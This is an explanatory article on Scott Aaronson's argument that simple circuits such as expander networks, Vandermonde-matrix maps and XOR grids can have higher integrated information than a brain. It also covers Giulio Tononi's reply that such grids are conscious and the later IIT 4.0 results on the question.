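# Scott Aaronson's expander-graph objection to integrated information theory

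## What the theory claims and how Aaronson's argument runs

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a mathematical theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first published in 2004. It ties consciousness to a quantity, Φ (phi), that measures how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. In May 2014 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argued on his blog that the theory must be false because very simple circuits can have a larger Φ than any human brain. Tononi replied about a week later that such circuits are conscious.

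That March, Aaronson wrote about the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the physical world is a mathematical structure in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*. Tegmark had also adopted IIT in his own work, and when Aaronson expressed doubts about the theory in a comment thread, Tegmark told him to back them up with a quantitative calculation. Aaronson produced one in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*.

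### From experience to a number

IIT starts with experience itself, an approach that Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, call "consciousness-first", whereas neuroscientists usually start with the brain and ask which of its processes accompany consciousness. The theory first identifies properties that, on reflection, every conceivable experience must have. Besides the fact that experience exists, the current list has five: an experience exists for the one who has it, it is specific, it is unified, it has definite borders, and it has an internal structure. Tononi and his collaborators call these properties axioms and turn each one into a postulate, a condition that a physical system must meet to be conscious.

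One axiom is that experience is unified. Someone looking at a bedroom sees its left and right sides together, as one scene, and could not have that same experience as two separate half-views. The matching postulate requires a set of units (neurons, say, or logic gates) to constrain its own past and future states in a way that no division into separate groups could reproduce. The axiom about borders leads to the further condition that, among overlapping sets of units, only the most integrated one is conscious. IIT's term for that set is a "complex".

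*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) uses two thought experiments to explain why the theory needs both information and integration. A photodiode can tell light from dark, but it has only two states, so entering one yields a single bit of information. A person who sees a screen light up rules out an immense number of other possible experiences. But having many states isn't enough without integration. The sensor of a one-megapixel camera amounts to a million photodiodes and can take 2^1,000,000 states, yet if someone cut the chip into a million pieces, each piece would work as before. Φ is supposed to measure the information that would be lost in such a cut.

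The formula for Φ has changed more than once, and the versions aren't interchangeable. In the 2004 theory, now known as IIT 1.0, Φ was the information that can pass across a system's weakest internal link. IIT 2.0 tied the calculation to the system's current state. IIT 3.0 appeared about two weeks before Aaronson's post, in Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi's *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). This version considers everything that a system's parts, singly and in combination, specify about its past and future, and Φ measures how much of that structure cutting the system would destroy. Under IIT 3.0, a purely feed-forward system, in which signals never loop back, cannot be conscious.

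The current version, IIT 4.0, uses two quantities. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) first use system integrated information, φ_s, to decide which of several overlapping candidates is the complex. They then calculate Φ by listing the causes and effects that each subset of the complex specifies, adding the overlaps among these to the list, and summing the integrated information of every item. Φ corresponds to the quantity of consciousness, and the structure formed by the causes, effects and overlaps corresponds to its quality, meaning what the experience is like.

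### Φ as Aaronson defined it

Aaronson complained that he had trouble finding a definition of Φ that fully specified the objects in its formulas, so he wrote one for computer scientists. His definition is close to Tononi's 2004 measure.

Suppose a system has n variables, each taking a value from a finite set S. In the simplest case, the variables are bits. The system's current state is x, and an update rule f maps each state to the next. A bipartition splits the variables into two non-empty groups, A and B. It divides an input y into y_A and y_B, and the output f(y) into z_A and z_B.

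To find out how much B depends on A, hold B's inputs at their actual present values, choose A's inputs uniformly at random, and see how much B's output varies. The measure of variation is Shannon entropy, H, which counts in bits how uncertain an outcome is. The result is the effective information from A to B:

EI(A→B) = H(z_B | A random, y_B = x_B)

If A has no influence on B, then B's output comes out the same every time and the entropy is zero. Effective information in the other direction, EI(B→A), comes from swapping the roles of the two groups, and the integration across this particular cut is the sum:

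Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

For a system of two bits, the sum ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 if each bit keeps its own value, and 2 if each bit copies the other at every step, because one bit of information then flows each way.

A system with more variables can be cut in two in many ways, so the next step is to search all bipartitions for the one with the least dependence across it, which determines how integrated the system is. If a system consists of two halves that never interact, the cut between them gives EI = 0 in both directions, so Φ = 0 however intricate each half is. Aaronson counted this in IIT's favour, because two separate brains, taken together, have a Φ at or near zero, and so the theory does not imply that they share a mind.

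Simply taking the smallest Φ(A,B), however, would give nearly every large system a tiny Φ, because one possible cut separates a single bit, which can exchange at most 2 bits of information with the rest. Tononi's remedy was to choose the cut that minimizes Φ(A,B) divided by the size of the smaller part, and then to report the undivided Φ(A,B) for that cut.

Some invented numbers may help. Imagine 100 bits in two halves of 50, thoroughly mixed within each half, with 10 bits of influence crossing in each direction. The cut between the halves has Φ(A,B) = 20, which comes to 0.4 after division by 50. Splitting off one bit gives 2, and division by 1 leaves it at 2. If no other cut scores below 0.4, the cut between the halves wins and Φ is 20 bits. Without the division, the answer could have been no higher than 2. (Aaronson could find no rule for what to do when several cuts tie for the lowest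 score, which turned out to matter for the first circuit he tried.)

Calculating Φ for a real brain would be difficult for other reasons. Nobody knows the brain's full wiring, it isn't obvious which variables should represent a neuron, and the number of bipartitions grows exponentially with n. Aaronson conjectured that even approximating Φ is NP-hard, which would mean that no one expects an efficient general method for it. He didn't reject IIT for these reasons, and his objection would stand even if the wiring were known and Φ were easy to compute.

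### The Pretty-Hard Problem

Before attacking the theory, Aaronson asked what a theory of consciousness would have to do to succeed. The philosopher David Chalmers called the question of why physical processes come with any experience at all the "Hard Problem". Aaronson thinks no scientific theory can answer it, because whatever the physical facts are, one can imagine a universe with the same facts in which nobody feels anything. One can imagine beings with a Φ a trillion times ours and no inner life, whatever the formula for Φ.

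He therefore judged IIT against a more modest goal, which he named the Pretty-Hard Problem. To solve it, a theory must determine which physical systems are conscious, and agree with common sense wherever common sense is clear. It need not explain why consciousness exists. A good theory should imply that most people are conscious and that dogs and horses are too, though less so. It should imply little or no consciousness in rocks, livers, colonies of bacteria or the digital computers of 2014, and no group mind in a room full of people on top of the individual ones. Since no instrument detects consciousness directly, Aaronson thought these easy cases were basically the only test available. A theory that passed could then be applied to octopuses, fetuses, brain-damaged patients and hypothetical AI.

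Chalmers liked the post, but replied in Aaronson's comment thread that the new name covered several different problems. He distinguished constructing a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious from constructing one that is correct. He thought the second task was more important and took it to be IIT's aim. He also distinguished determining whether a system is conscious from determining which states of consciousness it has. Two creatures might be equally conscious even if one could only see and the other could only hear, and a single number would not distinguish them. Chalmers was most interested in finding a correct theory that assigns states of consciousness to any physical system. He called IIT a candidate for a partial answer, since Φ gives only a degree of consciousness. This describes Φ accurately but slightly undersells IIT 3.0, which already had a separate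 structure meant to capture the quality of consciousness.

Chalmers's first distinction matters to the objection. If our only evidence is intuitions about particular systems, a theory that conflicts badly with them is probably wrong about the facts too. But Chalmers suggested that Tononi could also appeal to introspection and to the simplicity and elegance of the theory's principles, which might outweigh a few conflicts with intuition. Another commenter, Alex Mennen, doubted that "correct" means anything here unless the word "conscious" already refers to something definite. Mennen proposed a compromise in which a theory would predict what our intuitions would be once we understood a system in detail and had thought hard about what we mean.

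Aaronson later softened his position somewhat. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), he added that a solution should preferably also give the kind and amount of consciousness, and he included logic and simplicity among the tests. He kept the test of agreement with how people use the word in fairly clear cases, which his argument against IIT depends on.

### The argument and its premises

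Aaronson did not number his steps, but the argument has three premises:

1. According to IIT, a large Φ is sufficient for a large amount of consciousness, and the larger the Φ, the more consciousness there is.
2. Some circuits that perform only trivial operations have an enormous Φ, larger than that of a human brain.
3. Those circuits are not highly conscious.

Therefore IIT is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a defender of IIT has to reject at least one of them. The third premise is a weaker claim than it may look. Tononi had long accepted that a thermostat or a photodiode might have a tiny amount of consciousness, and Aaronson was willing to grant that. But he could not accept a theory on which a circuit for error-correcting codes, which does the kind of arithmetic a DVD player does, can be more conscious than a person by an arbitrarily large factor. He admitted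 that this assumes people have more consciousness than DVD players, whatever "consciousness" means.

Aaronson argues that high Φ isn't sufficient for consciousness, meaning that it doesn't guarantee it. His circuits are meant to be cases of high Φ without much consciousness. They are not evidence that consciousness can occur without high Φ, so high Φ could still be necessary, just as a candle can't burn without oxygen even though oxygen doesn't guarantee a flame. Aaronson allowed that a large Φ might be one necessary condition among many, and that looking for highly integrated regions might be a decent rule of thumb for locating consciousness in the brain. In his 2019 talk he suggested other possible conditions, including intelligent behaviour and a capacity to surprise outside observers.

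IIT would become a different theory if it claimed only that integration is necessary for consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues describe their postulates as both necessary and sufficient, and if an experience is identical to a complex's cause–effect structure, as IIT holds, then nothing further is required. The weaker theory could show that some systems are not conscious, but it could never establish that anything is, so it would leave half of the Pretty-Hard Problem unsolved.

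Premise 1 needs one refinement. Since 2004, only a complex has counted as conscious under IIT, and Aaronson's definition omits this requirement. A reader raised a version of this worry at the time, and Aaronson replied that he didn't expect an extra condition to be hard to meet and left it as an exercise. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) proved that, under IIT 4.0, certain simple rings of XOR gates are complexes and their Φ grows without limit.

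Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) challenge premise 1 most directly. In *Integrated information theory*, they deny that a high Φ has to mean more consciousness. They would describe a system's overall condition along several dimensions, such as its average Φ over time, how much its contents vary, and how complex they are. A large grid of inactive gates would have a high average Φ but score at the bottom on the other two, and its experience would be like an empty space in which nothing ever happens. This softens the conclusion, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that in IIT as published Φ does correspond to the quantity of consciousness, so they are in effect proposing to amend the part of the theory that Aaronson attacked.

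Tononi instead rejected premise 3. Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi pointed out that the calculation had not used IIT 3.0, but considered this minor and did not dispute premise 2.

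## Simple circuits with very large integrated information

The second premise is a mathematical claim, which Aaronson supported with one worked example, multiplication by a particular matrix, and a sketch of how to get a similar effect from ordinary logic gates. The example is correct under the definition of Φ given above, but the sketch has a gap. Neither covers IIT 4.0, which came nine years later.

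### A matrix that mixes everything

The system has n variables, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. All arithmetic is mod p, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. At each step the system replaces its state x, written as a column of n numbers, with Vx, where V is an n × n Vandermonde matrix. Row i of V is 1, i, i², …, iⁿ⁻¹. The entries of Vx are therefore the values at 1, 2, …, n of the polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of x.

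Pick any k rows of V and any k columns. If p is large enough, the k × k block where they meet is invertible, so no information gets lost in passing through it. (In ordinary arithmetic the determinants of these blocks are all positive whole numbers, if the rows and columns stay in order. A prime larger than all of them can't divide any of them, so none becomes zero mod p.)

Now split the variables into groups A and B. B's outputs depend on A's inputs only through the block formed by B's rows and A's columns. That block passes on as much as its size allows, and so does the block for the opposite direction. Each direction therefore carries min{|A|, |B|} · log₂p bits, the most that any system with these variables could manage, and

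Φ(A,B) = 2 · min{|A|, |B|} · log₂p

The identity matrix leaves every variable unchanged, so it is invertible and loses no information, but A has no influence on B and Φ = 0. To have a high Φ, a system must spread information between its parts as well as preserve it.

Because V spreads information so evenly, dividing Φ(A,B) by the size of the smaller group gives 2·log₂p for every bipartition, so they all tie for weakest. Before this division, Φ(A,B) ranges from 2·log₂p, when one variable stands alone, to n·log₂p for an even split. Aaronson knew of no rule for breaking the tie, so he concluded that Φ was undefined.

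IIT 2.0 did have a rule for ties. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) settle them in favour of the lowest undivided value. Applied to Aaronson's formula, this rule would give V a Φ of only 2·log₂p, however many variables it had. V would then count as barely integrated, even though it is as thoroughly mixed as a system can be.

Aaronson's way out works under either reading. He replaced V with a matrix W, made of the first n/2 rows of V with each row written twice (n being a multiple of 4). The smallest case has n = 4, and p = 11 is large enough. The rows of W are then (1,1,1,1), (1,1,1,1), (1,2,4,8) and (1,2,4,8), so the outputs are

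z₁ = z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

z₃ = z₄ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄

One cut separates {1,2} from {3,4}. If x₁ and x₂ are random and the other two inputs stay fixed, z₃ is equally likely to be any of 11 values, but z₄ always equals z₃ and adds no information. The flow is therefore log₂11, or about 3.46 bits, in each direction. The cut between {1,3} and {2,4} separates the twins, so each side receives two different sums and twice the information.

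| Cut | Flow each way (bits) | Φ(A,B) | Φ(A,B) ÷ smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 3.46 | 6.92 | 3.46 |
| {1,3} and {2,4}, or {1,4} and {2,3} | 6.92 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| Any one variable and the other three | 3.46 | 6.92 | 6.92 |

The cut that keeps the twins together has half the score of every other cut, so it determines Φ, which is 6.92 bits. This is half of the 13.84 bits that the four variables can hold in total.

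The same happens at any size. Suppose the smaller group, A, has a fraction c of the variables. Since W has only two copies of each row, A contains at least |A|/2 different rows and B at least |B|/2. In units of log₂p, the score of the cut is then at least 1/2 + min{1, (1 − c)/2c}. This limit is 3/2 for small c and falls to its lowest value, 1, only when the split is even. The winning cuts are the even splits that keep all twins together. There may be several, but they all have the same undivided value, so the tie does no harm:

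Φ = (n/2) · log₂p

Oddly, this repair produces a large, well-defined Φ by making the system less integrated. Across an even split, V carries n·log₂p bits and W carries half as many. Aaronson made this change so that the search would select the cut he wanted. He called it an "ironic little hack" and thought it exposed a worrying fragility in the definition.

We can compare the matrix with a person without knowing the Φ of a brain, because on this measure Φ can't exceed the number of bits in the system's state. Tononi's figures, which Aaronson quotes, are about 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex. If each neuron is either on or off, the brain's Φ is at most about 85 billion bits. Aaronson suggested n = 10¹⁴ for the matrix, which is large enough for the comparison to hold even with a much more detailed model of the neuron.

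### Error-correcting codes and real wires

Engineers use polynomial evaluation to protect data from errors. Two different polynomials with k coefficients can agree at no more than k − 1 points, so any k values are enough to recover the polynomial. CDs and DVDs use Reed–Solomon codes, which treat k numbers of data as the coefficients of a polynomial and store more than k of its values. With two coefficients, for instance, the polynomial is a straight line, and a disc that stores five points on it can lose any three to a scratch without losing the data. The thorough mixing that provides this protection also gives the matrix its high Φ, and Aaronson saw no hint of consciousness in that mixing.

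But V can't be built directly with one gate per output, because every output depends on every input and no physical gate has a billion input wires. Balduzzi and Tononi had already required that Φ be calculated on elementary components, and they showed that this can greatly change the result. A single gate that fires only when all eight of its inputs fire appears to give a system 8 bits of integrated information. When that gate is built from a tree of smaller AND gates, the figure drops to 1 bit, because everything has to pass through a bottleneck. Φ might drop in the same way for a real circuit that computes W.

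Aaronson thought this was a good objection, and replied that a circuit can mix information well even if each gate has only a few wires. Low-density parity-check codes, another family of error-correcting codes, work this way. More generally, he proposed wiring XOR gates as an expander graph, with n inputs on the left and n gates on the right. The graph is an expander if every set of k inputs connects to at least (1 + ε)k gates, or to all n if that is fewer, for some fixed ε above zero. Three wires per gate can be enough, and random wiring usually works.

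With XOR gates, good wiring nearly guarantees a good flow of information. If each gate has at most d wires in and out, a fixed fraction of the wires crossing any cut can be chosen so that they don't interfere with one another, and each of these carries a full bit. So for an even split of an expander, Φ(A,B) grows in proportion to n. But a very lopsided cut might have a slightly lower score after division, in which case that cut would determine Φ, and Φ would be tiny. Aaronson acknowledged that someone would have to "muck around a bit" to rule this out, as he had done with W. He felt safe in asserting that it could be done, but didn't prove it.

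A commenter called Jonas objected that a large expander has too many long wires to fit into physical space. Aaronson agreed, but pointed out that brains have the same problem. The cells that do the processing lie near the surface, and much of the interior is wiring. Any limit that geometry puts on the circuit's Φ would also apply to the brain's.

Another possible objection is that these circuits run one way, from inputs to outputs, and under IIT 3.0, systems without feedback aren't conscious. Aaronson answered this by feeding the output back in, so that x becomes Wx, then W²x, and so on. The same map acts at every step, and because it is linear, the information flow across a cut doesn't depend on the current state, so his version of Φ stays the same throughout.

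Computer scientists once thought that so much mixing must be hard to achieve. According to Aaronson, Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that any function that integrates information thoroughly needs a large circuit. Valiant then refuted the conjecture himself by finding superconcentrators. These networks can link any group of inputs to any equally large group of outputs along separate paths, and their number of wires grows only in proportion to n.

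### Grids and lines

The square grid that Tononi volunteered is even simpler, and counting wires is enough to estimate its Φ. It has n XOR gates in a square with √n on each side, and each gate takes its inputs from its immediate neighbours. A cut down the middle severs √n links, and each link carries one bit in each direction, so Φ(A,B) is about 2√n. Divided by n/2, this gives a score of 4/√n. Cutting off a small corner block of k gates severs fewer links, about 2√k, but gives a higher score of 4/√k, so the middle cut determines Φ. A grid of 100 by 100 gates has a Φ of roughly 200 bits, out of a possible 10,000.

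Cutting a line of gates in the middle breaks only one link, so Φ is 2 bits however many gates the line has. Aaronson gives the same scaling without the constants, with Φ proportional to √n for the grid and fixed for the line. He later cited the line's low Φ in arguing against Tononi.

The grid's Φ grows without limit, but slowly. A grid would need about 2 × 10²¹ gates to pass the ceiling of 85 billion bits for on–off neurons. Balduzzi and Tononi noted in 2008 that lattices can reach high Φ, but inefficiently.

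A grid is not an expander. A block of k gates in a grid has only about √k neighbours outside it, so the ratio of neighbours to gates shrinks towards zero as the block grows, whereas in an expander this ratio stays above a fixed minimum. Aaronson wrote only that a grid has "decent expansion". Later papers have blurred the difference. Barrett and colleagues call the plain square grid an "expander grid", and *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* refers to 2D grids "used in expander graphs". *The Problem with Phi* contains a related error, giving √n as the value for an n × n grid instead of a √n × √n grid.

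### Does the result survive in IIT 4.0?

The current theory measures integration in a way that is less favorable to W than the earlier measure. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) defines φ_s by how much less strongly a system specifies its own past and next states when it is cut into parts. It replaces each severed signal with random noise, measures the loss separately for causes and effects, and keeps the smaller figure. To find the weakest partition, it divides each partition's loss by the number of possible connections the partition severs. φ_s is the weakest partition's loss before that division. If several partitions tie, the current theory uses the one with the largest φ_s, whereas the 2008 rule used the smallest.

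A system can have a high φ_s only if its present state points clearly to a single past state. Repeated rows prevent this because many different pasts then lead to the same present. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, giving one unit in a group of four the same rule as another cut the information about the system's past from 4 to 1.5. The doubling that made Aaronson's calculation work would therefore tend to lower his circuit's φ_s today.

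In October 2026, Mayeux settled the matter by publishing a theorem about a different circuit, a ring of N on–off units. At each step, every unit takes the XOR of its own state and those of its next two neighbours clockwise. N must be at least 8 and not a multiple of 3. If N is a multiple of 3, the all-off state and the repeating pattern on, on, off both lead to the all-off state, so when the ring is all off, its previous state can't be determined. Under Mayeux's direction, language models wrote the formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

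One of the theorem's two parts establishes that the whole ring is a complex, a requirement missing from Aaronson's definition. If a partition severs even one input of an XOR unit, the unit's two possible next states become equally likely, and exactly one bit is lost. The loss in bits from any partition therefore equals the number of units that lose an input. Mayeux showed that partitions affecting one, two or three units always score higher, after division, than a certain split into three arcs that affects at most four. The weakest partition must then affect at least four units, so φ_s is at least 4. Any smaller part of the ring has a gap, which creates a weak point. For a part with m units, φ_s is at most 4m/(m + 1), which is always below 4.

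This holds in every state of the ring. But φ_s doesn't grow with the ring: the same inequalities imply that it stays below 8 at every size. The quantity that explodes is Φ, and Mayeux's bound for it applies to the state in which every unit is on:

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ · 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

Φ is more than 2.6 × 10⁷ with 20 units and more than 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ with 40. Since the XOR of three "on" signals is "on", the ring never leaves this state, so Φ is this large even though no unit ever changes.

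On Aaronson's measure, a line scored 2 bits and a ring would score only 4 bits at any size, because 2 bits pass each way between the two arcs on either side of a cut. A ring can have a very large Φ in IIT 4.0 because that version uses integration across a cut only to select the complex. If the ring is selected, even by a narrow margin, Φ is then the sum of the structure inside it.

That structure consists largely of overlaps. Any arc of three or more neighbouring units counts as a separate item, because it can't be divided without cutting a link. (Barrett and colleagues make the same point about grids and chains, where a group with gaps can be divided without cutting a link and so adds nothing as a whole.) Any collection of two or more arcs that share a unit counts as a further item. Three arcs through one unit yield 4 such collections, and ten arcs yield 1,013. For a ring of 20 units, Mayeux's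 proof uses 81 arcs through a single unit, which yield about 2.4 × 10²⁴ collections. Each adds only a tiny amount to Φ, but there are so many that together they far outweigh everything else.

The Φ of Mayeux's ring is far below the theoretical maximum. A system of N units has 2^N − 1 subsets that might specify causes and effects, and every collection of those subsets might count as an overlap. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, used this to show that Φ can grow no faster than roughly N² · 2^(2^N), which for 20 units has more than 300,000 digits. No system can reach the limit for all its subsets at once, because a larger group of units has little to add when a smaller group within it already fixes an outcome completely. Mayeux first conjectured that the ring's Φ would also grow doubly exponentially, but it does not, because only contiguous arcs count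 and a ring has fewer than N² of them.

Aaronson's expanders may score lower than the ring under these rules. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi found that the total for overlaps is greatest when subsets of the same size are equally integrated, which is possible with regular, grid-like wiring but not with random wiring. Nobody has shown that an expander has an exceptionally large Φ in IIT 4.0, or even that it is a complex. Barrett and colleagues describe the Φ of an inactive square grid as growing without limit, but Mayeux knew of no earlier proof of growth for any family of systems.

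Premise 2 therefore still holds mathematically, because whatever finite Φ a human brain has, some ring has more. It is less clear whether anyone could build that ring. On Mayeux's sharper estimate, which is not part of the formal proof, the Φ of a ring of N units grows roughly as 2^(N²/2). A ring would then need more than 10¹⁵ units to match the upper bound on Φ for a system of just 100 units. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjecture that the densely connected lattice at the back of the cortex has a "hyper-astronomical" Φ. If that Φ were anywhere near its upper bound, no ring in the physical universe could exceed it. A square grid might, since it has far more contiguous groups of units than a ring of the same size, but no one has proved how fast its Φ grows.

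## Tononi's acceptance of the conscious grid and the dispute over intuition

Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page essay, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*, and Aaronson posted it with a reply that quotes it at length. Aaronson later recalled Tononi remarking that a matrix is an abstraction and has no Φ, and that only a physical circuit applying the matrix has one. But Tononi agreed that a large network of XOR gates wired as an expander would be conscious, and added that the expander wiring wasn't necessary because a plain square grid would be enough.

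Tononi defended this conclusion by arguing that common sense is a poor judge of scientific theories, that integrated information theory follows from axioms about experience, that it explains facts about the brain, and that anyone who looks carefully at a blank wall can see why a grid might be conscious.

### Boiling water and ice

Tononi saw no reason to trust the feeling that a circuit can't be conscious, since people once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. He thought a theory of consciousness should be judged by the facts.

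Aaronson argued that people need to agree on what they are talking about before scientists can correct common sense about it, and he thought the study of consciousness had not yet reached that agreement. If a thermometer based on a new definition of temperature showed that boiling water is colder than ice, nobody would call this a discovery. Part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice, so dipping the thermometer in both is a way to calibrate it. Physicists eventually explained heat as molecular motion, which is not a commonsense idea, but their account gave the right answer for water and ice. If it hadn't, they would have been measuring something else and should have given it another name.

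Mathematicians accept that the standard definition of a continuous function has some odd consequences for curves that wiggle infinitely often near a point, but they would reject a definition that made the parabola x² discontinuous. Aaronson applies the same standard to theories of consciousness. He would let a theory surprise him about the hard cases of the Pretty-Hard Problem, but not about easy ones such as people and rocks.

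Adam McKenty, a commenter on the post, found a weakness in the thermometer analogy. We can feel heat in all kinds of objects, but each of us observes consciousness directly in only one. McKenty imagined people who had only ever felt heat in a single electric kettle. They would notice that it gets hot when someone plugs it in and switches it on. This rule would work for other electric kettles, but it would lead them to conclude wrongly that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. Aaronson answered that heat should be compared to the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence, rather than to consciousness itself, and that his Pretty-Hard Problem concerned those signs.

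This answer is a large concession, because Tononi claimed that a grid has experience without showing any signs of consciousness, and a test calibrated on those signs can't determine whether he is right.

The kettle example, however, shows only that we might be wrong to rule out a conscious grid. People once thought the Sun was clearly not a star, and astronomers reclassified it without changing what they meant by "star". But they could compare measurements of the Sun with measurements of other stars. Nobody can make a comparable measurement on a grid, so the case for its consciousness has to rest on whatever other support IIT has.

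### From axioms to a formula

Tononi relied mainly on his axioms and the postulates he draws from them. Aaronson had trouble tracing terms such as "mechanism" and "conceptual structure" back to ordinary mathematical objects, though he acknowledged that this might be his own fault. He also found the postulates plausible at best, and was far less confident in them than he was that he was conscious and his toaster wasn't.

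Aaronson's most serious complaint was that he could find no derivation of Φ in the papers, which discussed the postulates and then gave the formula. He asked why one should look for the weakest cut into two parts rather than three, and why the definition of Φ had kept changing if the postulates determine it uniquely. If the postulates had also been changing, he thought it sensible to wait until they settled.

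Virgil Griffith agreed with much of this. He had spent six and a half years working on the details of IIT and had just finished a PhD under the neuroscientist Christof Koch, one of the theory's best-known supporters. In June 2014 Aaronson published two letters from Griffith with a commentary, *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*. Griffith agreed "110%" that the missing derivation was a "pothole in the theory". He also thought that Φ could be at most a necessary condition for consciousness, and that Tononi might have to drop the claim that it is sufficient before hard scientists would accept IIT.

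IIT 4.0 allows partitions into any number of parts instead of only two, but a larger gap remains between the axioms and the formulas. Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, argue that its formulas need revision before they can apply to real physical systems, and that someone would then have to prove that only the revised version is consistent with the axioms. Until then, a person could accept every axiom and still deny that the grid is conscious, because a different formula might also fit the axioms and give the grid a low score.

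### The cerebellum

Tononi also appealed to evidence from the cerebellum, which has more than four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, while removing the cortex abolishes it. According to IIT, this is because the basic modules of the cerebellum have few connections with one another, so it should integrate little information. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, list this contrast among the basic facts that a theory of consciousness must explain.

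Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum isn't conscious. It might have a rich consciousness of its own, which a surgeon destroys without the patient finding out, and dreamless sleep might be full of experiences that nobody remembers. These ideas are implausible, but Tononi had just told him not to reject the conscious grid for being implausible. Aaronson said he would much sooner believe in a conscious cerebellum than in a conscious grid, because neuroscientists might one day discover hidden intelligence in the cerebellum, and he couldn't imagine them finding any in a mesh of XOR gates.

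Aaronson repeated the charge at a 2015 workshop on IIT at New York University. The science journalist John Horgan reported in *Scientific American* ("Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?") that Aaronson called the strategy "heads I win, tails you lose". Tononi replied, "We have to be prepared to be extremely surprised."

A commenter called Matt had given a better reply in 2014. Tononi had said only that the cerebellum plays no part in *our* consciousness, the one that can report its experiences, and there is direct evidence for that. IIT is supposed to predict the borders of a conscious system, so one can test it by asking which parts of the brain contribute to the experiences people report. Whether the cerebellum has a separate consciousness that can't report its experiences is another question. Aaronson acknowledged that Tononi had chosen his words carefully, but argued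 that a low Φ in the cerebellum could support IIT only if we infer that the cerebellum isn't conscious at all.

Matt seems to be right on this point. If IIT correctly predicts that the cerebellum lies outside the complex that supports our experience, it has passed a test, whatever goes on inside the cerebellum. But the result is about people and doesn't support the claim about grids.

The prediction is also less rigorous than it sounds, because Tononi inferred the cerebellum's low Φ from its wiring. As Barrett and colleagues point out, nobody has calculated Φ for the cerebellum, the cortex or any other real physical system. The formulas require the probabilities of a system's next state given only its present one, but in the usual models of the brain the next state also depends on earlier ones.

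The best-known experiments inspired by IIT face a similar limit. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response at the scalp. In awake people, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. The perturbational complexity index, a score based on this difference, helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have invented it without IIT. But they note that the results fit just as well with a "weak" IIT that looks for correlates of consciousness in particular experimental settings and doesn't identify experience with integrated information everywhere.

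The philosopher Adam Pautz, in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?* (2019), does not think that odd predictions are decisive against IIT. Some of the best theories in physics make odd predictions, and if a theory of consciousness fits the human data and is more elegant than its rivals, perhaps we should accept what it implies about other systems. This standard is reasonable, but weak IIT fits the same human data without implying that a grid is conscious, so the data do not favor strong IIT. The argument that the grid is conscious then rests on the strong theory's elegance and axioms.

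### The blank wall and the rope

In the last part of his essay, Tononi tried to change the reader's intuition with the example of a blank wall. The experience of looking at one contains a great deal, even though a blank wall seems like the simplest thing to look at. We are effortlessly aware of countless locations, of which ones are to the left of others or above them, and of which are close together. Tononi argued that something physical must specify all these relations, and that the elements of a grid do so whether they are on or off. On this view, the grid creates space from its own perspective rather than representing it for an outside observer.

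Aaronson took this to mean that, because we have a rich experience when we look at a wall, the wall must have one too. He objected that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall doesn't. Looking at a rope is also a structured experience. Some points are to the left of others, some lie between two others, and all of them fall into a single order, unlike the points on a wall. Yet on the version of Φ that Aaronson used, a line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is, so it is unclear why a wall's structure should count and a rope's should not.

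Griffith protested that neither Tononi nor Koch would make the silly inference that a wall is conscious because a person looking at it has a conscious experience. Aaronson apologized, but said he still couldn't find another meaning in the passage. One of his commenters, Will, had already suggested another reading, in which other grids might be conscious because some of the brain structures associated with our own experience are roughly grids.

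In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) developed this idea in detail. They first describe the experience of empty space as a collection of overlapping "spots" of every size. Every spot overlaps itself. For any spot, there is another that partly overlaps it, and the area they share is also a spot (connection), as is their combined area (fusion). Spots contain smaller spots and lie inside larger ones (inclusion). Other spatial properties follow from these, such as the distance between two spots, which is given by the smallest spot that contains both.

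Haun and Tononi then looked for the same pattern in a physical system by simulating a line of eight on–off units, each connected to itself and its immediate neighbours, with every unit off. The units form 255 possible groups, and 133 of these specify causes and effects that can't be reduced to those of smaller parts. These 133 items have 7,976 two-way overlaps and more than 870,000 three-way overlaps, and most of the items connect, fuse and include one another as the spots do. When they scrambled the wiring, the number of items rose to 153, but none had all the required relations.

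Some evidence from the brain fits this account. Much of the visual cortex has grid-like wiring, and people who lose the visual cortex on one side typically don't notice that half of their visual space has gone. Haun and Tononi also predict that changing the sideways connections in such an area should warp experienced space even if the neurons' activity stays the same. In one experiment they repeatedly showed people points of light at two positions in synchrony, to alter the connections between the corresponding places in the cortex. Afterwards, points that were further apart looked closer together than before.

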